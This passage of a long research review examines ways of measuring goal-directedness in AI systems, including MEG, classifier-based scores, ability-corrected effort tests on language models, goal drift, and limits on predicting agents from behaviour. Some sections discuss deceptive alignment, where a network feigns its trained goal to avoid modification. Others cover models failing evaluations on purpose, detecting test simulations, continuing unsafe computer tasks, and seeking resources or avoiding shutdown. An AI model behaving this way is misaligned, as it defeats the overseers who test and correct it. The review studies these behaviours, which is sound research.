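*Measuring Goal-Directedness* has no forum posts in its reference list. Its acknowledged sources are *Discovering Agents*, Dennett for the philosophy, and Ziebart for the mathematics. It describes *Agents and Devices* as the most closely related earlier work.

Kenton and colleagues listed two accounts from the forum literature, Ngo's six traits and Flint's optimizing systems, among earlier accounts of agents, and referred readers to the 2021 literature review for a broader survey. They presented these accounts as alternatives to their own definition, and thought that each of Ngo's traits left room for interpretation. So people who developed the formal measures knew the forum debate, but this doesn't establish that MEG descends from it. MEG resembles Shimi's focus, since both measure how far a system is from a family of policies that includes imperfect ones,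 but MacDermott and colleagues cited neither version of focus. Everitt is a personal link between MEG and the forum debate, having directed Mikulik to Dennett during the original dispute.

### The mouse without cheese

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen criticized the measure in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, partly by describing cases in which they thought it gives absurd results. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good at getting it, so the measure can't distinguish wandering about from the best pursuit of cheese. They concluded that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. A stone that wants cheese raises the same difficulty, because it can't move and so can't do better or worse at getting it.

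This objection fails against the actual formula, which gives every system a score of 0 when no policy can affect the outcome, as MacDermott and colleagues had proved. Rajcic and Søgaard accepted in their main text that the proof may resolve the case of the stone, but argued in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available in such a case, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. They are equal only in that none shows any evidence of the goal. The objection would work against Shimi's first version of focus, which gives the maximum score to every system in a room without bananas.

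In Rajcic and Søgaard's third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. They thought the verdict depends on how one models the situation. If the only target is whether the mouse falls in, all policies do equally well and the score is again 0. If the targets include the direction from which it falls in, a mouse that always goes left can score 1 bit. The result does depend on the model, but MacDermott and colleagues had already described this dependence on targets.

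When there is no cheese to get, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that is indifferent to it both score 0 on MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard wanted a measure that distinguishes having a goal from being able to reach it, and MEG can't do that in an environment where the goal is out of reach. To tell the two mice apart, a tester would have to put them somewhere they could get cheese.

### Goals of different sizes

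Their objection about precision is more serious. An observer who says that the mouse wants cheese has not specified whether the mouse wants this piece or any piece, now or later, or whether it only wants to stop being hungry. A general method for telling a goal apart from the same goal with one added condition would need precise definitions of both, which are impractical outside toy examples.

In CliffWorld, when the goal covered four squares, the agent followed the best policy for that reward, which was to head for the nearest of them. MEG was 18.9 for the actual reward but 35.4 for the best utility function found, which favored only the nearest squares. The higher score therefore went to a goal narrower than the one that produced the behavior. The narrow goal does predict the agent's behavior in that grid better. But if someone blocked the nearest squares, an agent that planned for the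 original reward would go to the others, which the narrow goal would not predict.

### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also described a case in which they thought nobody could compute the score. Two mice look for the same cheese and move at the same time. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Because each decision affects the other, the arrows in the causal model form a loop, and the usual way of calculating probabilities no longer works. If the mice compete, one may walk away from the cheese as a bluff. Game theorists can handle some such cases by dividing the problem into smaller games, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

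Part of the difficulty comes from how the mice are described. Two mice that choose simultaneously can't each respond to the other's current choice. If each responds to the other's previous move, the loop disappears, and MEG can treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment. Exponential growth makes a calculation slow rather than impossible. MacDermott and colleagues had already mentioned this limit.

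The objection still has force when the second mouse adapts to the first one's strategy. Scoring the first mouse requires knowing how well it would do under other policies, which depends on how the second mouse would react to them. An observer who holds the second mouse's behavior fixed will get a different score from one who lets it adapt. This question is likely to come up often with AI systems that deal with people and with each other.

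Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system would not avoid these problems, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the tasks only involved sorting points into groups, and a classifier that fails on a network's weights might succeed on its activations.

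### Whether a follower of Dennett loses anything

Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure". In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They added that anyone who uses Dennett's account to justify the measure has to give up objectivity, because that account allows several interpretations of the same system to be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

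A follower of Dennett could accept most of this. If having a goal just is being predictable in a certain way, then a measure of fit measures the right thing, and there is no further property to measure. A relation can also be objective. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but not on anyone's opinion. Similarly, anyone who uses the same variables and utility function will find that the 80% mouse scores 0.28 bits. Dennett himself held that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success is an objective matter.

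The result of such a test depends on which variables the modeler chooses. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argued that any measurement of agency depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments about where the system ends, what causes its actions, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. They noted that even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° seems to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. Kenton and colleagues had acknowledged a similar dependence in their own test. When a model includes a thermometer, its blueprint and the accuracy of its readings, their algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision, but it labels the thermometer instead if the modeler leaves out the blueprint.

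Abel and colleagues suggested that Dennett's criterion of usefulness might become a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. MEG shows that prediction alone is not enough, because the highest-scoring targets are always the system's own actions. An observer who chose the frame with the best predictions would therefore face the triviality problem again. The rule would also need a penalty for complicated goals, like the one in *Agents and Devices*, or a reason to care about some outcomes more than others.

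These choices are only a small problem for a Dennettian who states them openly when describing a system. They are a bigger problem for someone who wants to regulate AI systems by their goal-directedness, because a company could choose variables that produce a low score. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the targets, such as control over money or computers. This seems workable, though it would miss any goal that nobody thought to include.

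Rajcic and Søgaard were open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, since MacDermott and colleagues had listed the dependence on variables among their limitations. Rajcic and Søgaard instead proposed watching how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations with many agents.

Later writers have drawn opposite lessons from that dependence. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, an argument about why AI systems might try to manage human oversight, cited MEG as an answer to the worry that ascribing goals is only interpretation, because the measure makes the interpretation explicit. Clark also noted that a high score shows that behavior is close to maximizing some function, not that this function is the system's own. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides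 a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects frame-dependence because agency could then not be an objective feature of a system, and looks instead for a difference in how systems process information. But this consequence counts against frame-dependence only if we already know that agency is objective. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, took the criticism of behavioral measures as a reason to examine a model's internal representations alongside its actions.

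## Tests that can be run on trained policies and language models

Researchers had tested most of the formal measures only on small grids. Xu and Rivera (2024) complained in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute in realistic settings, and looked for one that a trained classifier could estimate. Their project is linked to the forum debate, since Ngo mentored it, Kokotajlo gave feedback on drafts, and an appendix compares their formula with those of Orseau and Kosoy.

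### Two ways of picking a policy

Most earlier measures look for a goal that fits a policy. Xu and Rivera asked instead how easily a policy turns up when someone starts from a goal. They compared two ways of picking a policy at random. One is to choose an action for every state by chance. The other is to draw a random reward function and take a policy that is optimal for it, or nearly so. The score of a policy π is

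G(π) = P(π, if picked through a reward) ÷ P(π, if picked by chance).

In a toy example with two rooms, the agent can stay in each room or cross to the other. This makes four policies, each with a probability of 1/4 if one is chosen at random. Each of the four moves has a random reward between −1 and 1, and the agent cares almost entirely about long-run reward.

| Policy | Probability of being optimal | G |
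|---|---|---|
| Go to room A and stay there | 17/48 | 1.42 |
| Go to room B and stay there | 17/48 | 1.42 |
| Keep crossing back and forth | 14/48 | 1.17 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | 0 | 0 |

The last policy is optimal only if the two rooms are equally good, which almost never happens with random rewards. The score handles the triviality problem well because it depends on how often a random reward function fits the policy, not on whether one exists. Its drawback is that a guard dog that stays wherever its owner puts it would score 0.

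Xu and Rivera also tried a third way of picking, which uses *sparse* reward functions that give almost no reward except in a few places. They used sparsity as a simple substitute for description complexity and expected it to favor far-sighted policies, because an agent may have to travel far to reach a reward.

Nobody can list every reward function for a large environment, so they estimated the score indirectly. They generated equal numbers of policies in two of these ways and trained a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having come from a reward, the score is p / (1 − p). For example, a probability of 80% gives a score of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

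### What the classifiers learned

The first experiment used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states, four actions, and the option of staying put. Policies that came from rewards stayed put less often and passed through states with more exits. Whether a policy stayed put was the most useful clue for the classifiers. They could not reliably distinguish sparse rewards from ordinary random ones.

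Xu and Rivera next used Taxi, a standard exercise with 500 states in which a program learns to pick up and deliver a passenger. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on ordinary random rewards, and this time the classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. It was harder to determine whether the classifiers had learned to recognize goal-directedness or something that correlates with it.

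Xu and Rivera took policies that had learned the real taxi job and changed 70 to 80 of their actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as highly as the intact ones. In another test, they altered policies to stay put less often, and a classifier rated these above the competent taxi policies. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers might be measuring how often a policy stays put, and called the Taxi tests inconclusive. That seems right. The ratio is a reasonable definition, but the classifier is only a proxy for it and could give a good score to a taxi that drives around aimlessly.

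Xu and Rivera also applied the idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on school mathematics with feedback on every token (a short piece of text), and others with feedback on one random token per text. They then applied a classifier to the models' internal activity. On copies trained with a different set of problems, it correctly ranked feedback on one token as the sparsest, feedback on ten tokens next and feedback on every token last. This shows that the type of feedback affects a model's internal activity in a way that can be detected on new data. It is weak evidence about goals, because correcting a model less often doesn't by itself make it pursue something. Xu and Rivera acknowledged that the classifier might be responding to some general feature of their training process.

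### Unable or not trying

None of this distinguishes a system that can't succeed from one that isn't trying, which Shimi had wanted his first measure of focus to do. MEG doesn't either, since a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time scores the same whether it is clumsy or half-hearted. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* criticizes both MEG and the 2021 literature review for this, and proposes a measure that corrects for ability. Shah and Everitt co-wrote the paper.

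They defined goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The score compares three levels of performance:

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated its abilities.

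Nobody can directly observe the result a model would get with full use of its abilities. To estimate it, Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide naturally into parts, tested each model on the parts separately, and simulated an agent that performs each part of the whole task as well as the model did on that part alone.

The tasks took place in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. In the separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. In each of 10,000 runs, the simulation took the true heights, added errors like those the model had made in the separate test, and stacked the two blocks that were tallest by these estimates.

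Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm, so a random choice averages 16. One model measures well when that is its only job, and the simulation based on its errors builds the 18 cm tower nine times in ten and the 16 cm tower otherwise, for an average of 17.8. When the model has to build the tower itself, it measures carelessly and averages only 17.2. Its score is

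(17.2 − 16) ÷ (17.8 − 16) = 1.2 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.67.

A second model measures badly even when measuring is its only task. Its simulated and actual averages are both 17.0. Its towers are shorter than the first model's, but it scores 1 because it did as well as it could.

Three other tasks tested different kinds of effort:

- **Thinking:** given the heights, divide the blocks between two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible. The separate tests covered thinking of arrangements, working out their heights and choosing the best.
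- **Planning and building:** do the same, but build the towers step by step. One action in five went wrong at random, and one reply in five contained a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- **Everything combined:** plan and build the two towers without knowing the heights, so that the model has to measure first.

### What eight models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. No model clearly used its full abilities on all four tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on the two measuring tasks might have been due to chance. Several models used their full abilities only on the thinking task.

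The most common fault was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got readings of 10.17 and 10.29 cm for two of them, a difference far smaller than the typical error. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

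A lack of ability does not easily explain this example, since the model described the better method and had the means to use it. Another possible explanation is that models get worse as a conversation grows longer. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the main cause.

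The score also differed from task success. No model did the planning and building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built about as well as they had when tested on building alone. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in that separate test but did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only the task. Two other tests gave similar rankings, with exceptions among the Gemini models. One counted how many readings a model took when estimating a single height. In the other, the model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through, and the test recorded how far the model got in rebuilding it.

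However, persistence is an ambiguous sign of a goal. Some weaker models kept measuring because they got stuck repeating themselves. People can also stick with a goal long after they would do better to switch. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated an experiment that shows this tendency in people, and found that most language models differed from people in how strongly they showed it.

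Encouragement had a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its two-block towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even when encouraged, it performed far below what the simulation predicted for full use of its abilities. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar imbalance with ten different prompts and five models of about the same age. Discouraging prompts reliably reduced effort and quality, while encouraging ones helped only some models. One discouraging prompt told the model there was "no point in trying hard". A model that then does less may be following an instruction, so this is poor evidence that its motivation changed.

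### Slacking on the small tasks

The method assumes that models try their hardest on the separate tests. A model that measured every block only once, whether or not it had anything else to do, would score about 1, because the simulation would count its carelessness as inability. The score therefore detects a drop in effort between small tasks and large ones, but it can miss effort that is equally low on both.

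Everitt and colleagues stated this assumption and thought their results supported it, because otherwise the models would have appeared fully goal-directed. But the results show only that the models tried harder on small tasks than on large ones, not that any model did its best on the small ones.

Unlike the test in *Agents and Devices*, the method also doesn't compare a goal-based explanation of the system with a mechanical one. A short script that measures each block fifty times and stacks the two that seem tallest would score about 1. Someone who asks whether a system has a goal at all, as the forum critics did, would want to know why the script counts as goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues asked a narrower question, how fully a system uses its abilities for a goal it has been given, and the script's score is correct for that question.

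### Goals that nobody put in the prompt

As Everitt and colleagues acknowledged, the score measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt. It doesn't cover goals acquired in training, which were the subject of the dispute over mesa-optimizers. They noted that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block many times. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have scored low because it made little effort to build towers, or because it was pursuing brevity quite effectively.

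A high score is no more informative about acquired goals. A model that wanted something else, but worked carefully for the time being because that suited it, would also score 1. To study such a goal, a tester would have to guess what it is and set up a situation in which it conflicts with the prompt, much as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. The correction for ability could still help. A tester who suspected that a model wanted to save effort could measure how much effort it can save when asked to, and compare that with how much it saves unasked.

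Another way to allow for ability is to judge what a system attempts, whether or not it succeeds. *Just Do It!?* (2025) does this for agents that operate a computer, using tasks where a sensible agent would stop because the request is unsafe, contradictory or impossible. On average, the models showed an intention to continue in 80.8% of cases. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, completed only 21.1% and 17.7% of the undesirable actions, which made them look safe. But they showed the intention in 84.4% and 88.8% of cases, so their low completion rates reflected a lack of skill at using a computer rather than restraint.

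Another language model judged the intentions and agreed with human judges 93.75% of the time. This answers part of the original charge, since it means people and a fixed procedure can reach the same verdict, but it doesn't establish why the agent acted. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a study of whether AI agents take steps such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, cautions that an agent may take such a step because its instructions were ambiguous or because it had learned an association.

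### Newer models

The models that Everitt and colleagues tested are now well out of date. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison on newer models in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, which appeared in October. They don't cite Everitt's paper, but they too predicted how well a model should do from its abilities, then measured the gap between that prediction and its actual performance.

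They gave 15 models customer-service tasks for an imaginary bank, where the model had to follow the bank's rules while using its software. They scored each model on seven aspects of its conduct, such as planning, choosing actions and recovering from mistakes. To predict these scores, they used results from general tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities, and a formula fitted only to models from other companies. Some of the overall results, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

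| Model | Predicted | Observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.67 | 70.7 | +8.03 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.33 | 68.9 | +6.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.47 | 72.8 | +6.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.34 | 65.1 | −3.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.73 | 56.0 | −5.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.54 | 54.8 | −13.74 |

The ranking of the gaps stayed fairly stable when Guo and colleagues divided the tasks into separate groups. When they restarted three of the models from the same points in the same conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly broke the bank's rules, GLM-5.2 did so less often, and Claude Fable 5 only occasionally. Telling the models to check the requirements first did not change that order.

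These gaps are real differences in conduct, but they don't establish differences in effort. In Everitt's design, the separate tests are parts of the task itself, so a shortfall on the whole task is hard to attribute to a missing skill. General tests of science knowledge or long documents don't cover everything a bank's assistant has to do, and the formula removed only about 37% of the squared error left by a plain average, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may lack some skill that the seven tests missed. Each gap is also relative to other models, so all the gaps could be zero if every model fell equally short of what it could do.

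Other recent work tests whether a model keeps to its goal over time. *Technical Report* (2025) introduced a test of *goal drift* and found that all the agents it evaluated tended to drift further from their assigned goal when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to do something else. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models in a simulated stock-trading job, and most of them held to their goal even under deliberate pressure. But many drifted when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

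The second result makes it hard to justify a single score for a model. The model's abilities and assigned goal were the same in both conditions, and only the history it was shown differed. A tester who left out the second condition would have reported that the newer models were reliably goal-directed.

### What past behavior cannot determine

Even a good measurement of a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out exactly how much an observer can conclude. Their main results assume that:

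- the agent acts as if it has a model of what causes what in the world;
- it always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model;
- its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was trained (they called this *grounding*);
- the observer can see how much utility the agent gets, and has data on every decision it could take.

These assumptions make the observer's task easier by removing the need to infer the goal. The observer still can't see the agent's model of the world.

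Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its goal is to maximize the number of patients who recover. In training, A cures 60% of patients and B cures 40%. The hospital plans to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to a level that only 40% of the original patients had.

| Treatment | Original patients at that level (40%) | Everyone else (60%) | Possible recovery rate with the drug |
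|---|---|---|---|
| A | All recovered | Unknown at that level | 40% to 100% |
| B | Half recovered | Unknown at that level | 20% to 80% |

One AI might believe that A would now cure 80% of patients and B only 20%. Another might believe that A would cure 40% and B 80%. Both sets of beliefs match everything that happened in training, and both AIs have the same goal, but the first will choose A and the second B. Watching them longer in the original hospital would never tell them apart.

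Bellot and colleagues proved that an observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better under every model of the world that fits the data. In the example, this would happen if 90% of the original patients already had the right blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them. Treatment A would then cure at least 90%, while B could cure at most 45% + 10% = 55%. Familiar situations are therefore more predictable, and training in several environments narrows the possibilities further. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and nobody knows what, the observer can't rule out any decision.

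Goals acquired in training make the problem worse. In the original example, the AI's expected advantage for A over B could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. Suppose the AI has instead learned its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the hospital's measure are also healthy by the AI's. The range widens to between −64 and +82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea relates to the hospital's measure, the range is −100 to +100, and past behavior gives no information about what the AI will choose.

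Everitt had made this point informally to Mikulik during the forum debate. The proof shows that knowing a system's goal helps predict what it will do in new situations only if one also knows something about its beliefs.

These limits apply to what an observer can *guarantee*. Someone with good reason to think that the medical AI's beliefs about the new patients are accurate could still predict its behavior confidently, and might usually be right. Some evidence also suggests that language models' beliefs are orderly enough to be useful. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gave models decisions that depended on an unknown fact, and asked about each case with 16 different prompts. For the most capable models, assuming a single belief about each case was enough to reconstruct all 16 answers, with accuracy scores above 0.90 (guessing gives 0.5). But varying the prompts is a milder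 test than changing the world the fact is about, as the second drug does for the medical AI.

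## Whether behavior alone can settle the question

If a system's past behavior doesn't determine what it will do in a new situation, the natural next step is to look inside it, as Hubinger had wanted to do from the start. In a June 2020 forum post, Shimi argued instead that goal-directedness is a property of what a system does, whatever goes on inside it. He didn't object to examining a network's internals, but thought the purpose was to predict its behavior.

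### An argument from safety

Shimi started from Shah's questions about whether less goal-directed systems are safer and whether they can compete with goal-directed ones. Answering them means predicting a system's safety and competitiveness from its goal-directedness. Shimi held that safety and competitiveness depend only on behavior, and concluded that goal-directedness should too. Otherwise, two systems that act identically, and are therefore equally safe, could differ in goal-directedness, and the prediction would fail. On this view, a huge lookup table and a machine with a little man inside are equally goal-directed if they always act the same way.

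He noted that the argument needs a further assumption, that different levels of goal-directedness always come with different levels of safety or competitiveness. The commenters attacked both the assumption and the logic. One of them compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether they are safe to be around, but one of two equally angry people may be tired and go to bed instead of starting a fight. The commenter also thought that a behavioral definition of anger would leave out a lot, since angry people fantasize about punching others, and people can pretend to be angry. Shimi replied that if he only wants to predict whether someone will punch him, it doesn't matter whether the anger is real or pretended, as long as the person would act exactly the same in every situation.

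Another commenter pointed out that we can predict one thing from another even if the two don't depend on the same facts. A doctor can predict from a lung infection that a patient will cough, but nobody would define the infection as a pattern of coughing. In this commenter's view, goal-directedness similarly causes behavior, and it is only one possible cause of dangerous behavior. A machine could be dangerous in the way a nuclear weapon is, by making large, irreversible changes too fast for anyone to stop it. A system with no goal might then be just as unsafe as one with a bad goal, which contradicts Shimi's assumption.

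Shimi conceded these criticisms and admitted that he had no conclusive argument left. He wrote that the best he could do was try to build a behavioral definition and see if he failed. He set aside only the commenter's remark that the main reason to study goals is that humans have them, because his questions were about AI.

He still wanted to give two systems with the same behavior the same level of goal-directedness. This conclusion is easier to defend than his argument for it. If two systems would act alike in every possible situation, nothing either one did would show which of them people had built, and neither would be more dangerous than the other. Someone might still care about the difference for another reason, such as whether one of the systems can suffer.

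### Behavior in every situation

Shimi's claim is about *complete* behavior, which includes what a system would do in situations that never arise. On that reading, Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs behave differently, although they play alike under the normal rules. An agent that seeks doors also behaves differently from one that seeks red things.

But no tester can observe all of a system's behavior. A maze of 15 by 15 squares with walls round the edge has 169 squares inside. If each can be open or blocked, there are 2¹⁶⁹ possible layouts, more than 10⁵⁰. Many would make useless mazes, but nobody could test an agent on more than a tiny fraction of the rest. Other situations are hard to stage. A tester can simulate an opportunity to take over a company's computers, but the system may detect the simulation.

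Shimi accepted that knowing a system's complete behavior would take a ridiculous, possibly infinite, amount of computation. The commenter who had brought up anger thought this made the idea a poor guide. Apart from an infinite lookup table, the commenter didn't see how two generally intelligent systems could be built to act alike everywhere but think differently, so the case shouldn't shape our everyday concepts. The commenter compared letting it do so to telling a rocket engineer that "length" is a bad concept because an engine and a door handle have the same length at the speed of light.

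The commenter's other example was AlphaGo. The full program searches through many possible games before it moves, but one of its networks plays well without any search. An observer would find it difficult to tell from their play that they work differently. Someone who knows the difference can better predict how each will handle a position that nobody has seen it play.

A third commenter raised the triviality problem again, citing Stuart Armstrong's theorem that nobody can infer an agent's values from its behavior without making assumptions about the agent. Shimi answered that he did make such assumptions, since taking the intentional stance means treating the system as rational. But he admitted that two goals might still fit the behavior equally well, and that he didn't know how to choose between them.

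In August 2021 he restated his position in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, because he thought his earlier posts had been confused and might make him look like a behaviorist. He separated two tasks, as he had in 2020. The first is defining goal-directedness, which means working out the range of things a goal-directed system might do. At the time, he could not say whether a given behavior belonged in that range. The second is detecting goal-directedness in an actual system. He thought this probably requires knowledge of the system's structure, because there may be no other practical way to find out what it will do. He also saw more value than before in asking what a system could have come to believe, given its training data and learning algorithm. Bellot and colleagues later proved that such beliefs matter a great deal for prediction.

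Shimi argued that even people who prefer a structural definition of goal-directedness need to formalize the range of behaviors, because they would choose the structure for the behavior it produces. He thought he would be wrong if nobody could formalize that range, but he had seen no convincing argument that it was impossible.

The restatement is more defensible than the original, but it doesn't answer the charge. It defines goal-directedness by a system's complete behavior, which nobody can observe, so it isn't an operational test. Such a test has to detect goal-directedness from a sample of behavior and whatever the tester can learn about the system's internals.

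### A system that hides its goal

A sample of behavior is least reliable when the system has a reason to make it misleading. *Deceptive Alignment*, part of Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 work on mesa-optimizers, describes this possibility. Suppose that training rewards a network for opening chests, but the network wants keys, understands that it is in training, and cares about keys in the distant future. If it goes after spare keys now, gradient descent will change it, and it may stop wanting keys. If it opens chests as its makers intend, it will stay as it is and can collect keys later. The network therefore has a reason to act as if it wanted chests, provided that its goal extends beyond the next update.

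Ngo raised this problem in the comments on the 2021 literature review, as one reason he thought observed behavior was not enough for analyzing goal-directedness. The training record would show an agent that is good at opening chests. A formal measure based only on this record, such as the probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate, would give the network the same result as an honest one. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) later argued in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that highly capable systems trained like today's best models could learn to act deceptively to get more reward.

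Shimi agreed that observed behavior is not enough, but denied that the intuitions in the review were limited to it. He hoped for a definition that people could check with interpretability tools and formal verification, which might help them avoid deception during training. Ngo accepted that he had overlooked this middle ground, but said his objection still applied to the intentional stance, which does not use such tools.

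A commenter on Shimi's restatement raised the problem again, asking how it could handle a system that can temporarily imitate any behavior. Shimi's first reaction was that the system must eventually behave in a goal-directed way to accomplish anything. It might achieve one goal by pursuing another, such as building a robot to do the job, but he found it hard to imagine a system achieving its goal without pursuing any goal. He also wrote that he wasn't yet sure that people can detect deception.

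This reply protects the definition, because the network's complete behavior includes what it does once nobody can change it, but it doesn't help a tester who needs a verdict before then. It does suggest that deception threatens some tests more than others. The network in the example still looks strongly goal-directed while it hides its real goal, so it would mislead a test for which goal it has but not a test for whether it has one at all. Even the second kind of test can be fooled, though, because a system may fail an evaluation on purpose when failing is useful to it, as Arghal and colleagues point out.

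### Goals as mechanisms

Kokotajlo had asked why the literature review left out what he saw as the obvious definition. In his definition, the standard case is a system that explicitly represents a way the world could be, considers various plans, and acts on the one that seems most likely to bring it about. Other systems are goal-directed if they are relevantly similar to it. Shimi thought this was just the intentional stance. Kokotajlo agreed that the two were close but said that Dennett counts a system as similar only if we can predict it well by treating it as the standard case, which rules out considering its internal structure.

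In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), Mark Xu (not the Xu of Xu and Rivera) tried to describe the other kind of similarity. He did the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Hubinger as his mentor. He called an agent *behaviorally* goal-directed if goals help us predict what it does, and *mechanistically* goal-directed if they help us predict what is inside it. Roughly, a mechanistically goal-directed agent can be separated into a goal and a process that optimizes for it.

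He explained the difference with an analogy from computer science. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string of symbols one at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. In a *deterministic* automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state. In a *nondeterministic* one, it may lead to several, and the automaton accepts the string if any route ends in an accepting state. For every nondeterministic automaton there is a deterministic one that accepts exactly the same strings, but it may need far more states. For example, to accept strings of 0s and 1s in which the tenth symbol from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs only 11 states, while a deterministic one needs 1,024 because it has to keep track of the last ten symbols.

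Since the two machines accept the same strings, behavior does not, strictly speaking, determine whether a machine is nondeterministic. Mark Xu suggested calling a machine *behaviorally* nondeterministic if its behavior is simpler to describe that way, and *mechanistically* nondeterministic if its internal steps branch. By these definitions, the machine with 1,024 states is behaviorally nondeterministic but mechanistically deterministic. Similarly, a large collection of fixed rules might be easiest to describe by a goal even though it contains no goal.

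Shimi liked the analogy but doubted that anyone could build a truly nondeterministic mechanism, as opposed to one that chooses at random. He also objected to another of Mark Xu's examples, a maze-solver that might be using either good rules of thumb or a systematic search. Shimi argued that the two methods would behave the same way only in the mazes used for training and testing.

Mark Xu adapted four of the review's five tests to mechanisms. For instance, the part of the agent that holds the goal should be compact, and the optimizing process should work in a broad range of environments. He dropped the test about long time spans because he thought that far-sighted agents are more dangerous than short-sighted ones but not more goal-directed. Internally, the two kinds of agent may differ only in a single number, the *discount*, which sets how quickly a reward loses value with delay. A reward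 ten steps away is worth about 0.1% of its full value if the agent takes off half the value for each step, and about 90% if it takes off 1%.

He then offered a set of conjectures about when the two kinds of goal-directedness go together. The main one is that an agent which is behaviorally goal-directed will also be mechanistically goal-directed. The others spell this out:

- An agent that tends to achieve its goal contains explicit optimization.
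- If it does so efficiently, it applies a lot of optimization, and if it does so reliably, the optimizing mechanism is robust.
- An agent that appears to have a goal from a narrow range of likely ones represents that goal explicitly.
- A goal that generalizes in a desirable way is expressed in high-level concepts.
- A goal that is large in scale and long in time is simple.

The conjectures hold only under certain assumptions, such as a sufficiently complicated goal and sufficiently varied environments. Barnett's nearest-key network shows why. It stores no goal, yet it appears to seek keys until someone puts one behind a barrier. The conjecture is that no collection of rules would keep looking goal-directed across a wide enough variety of mazes. Whether that is right depends largely on how much optimization a set of rules can store in advance, which Mark Xu left open. Shimi broadly agreed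 with the conjectures for agents that are competent enough and generalize well enough.

If the main conjecture is true, a behavioral test in varied surroundings is also evidence about mechanism, and the dispute over mesa-optimizers matters much less. However, Shimi noticed that when a system contains a plain optimizing process, a simple model of that process may predict the system better than the intentional stance does. Such a system could therefore fail a test that counts systems as goal-directed only if a goal explains them better than a mechanism does, even though it is the clearest example of a system with a goal.

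### A language model in a grid

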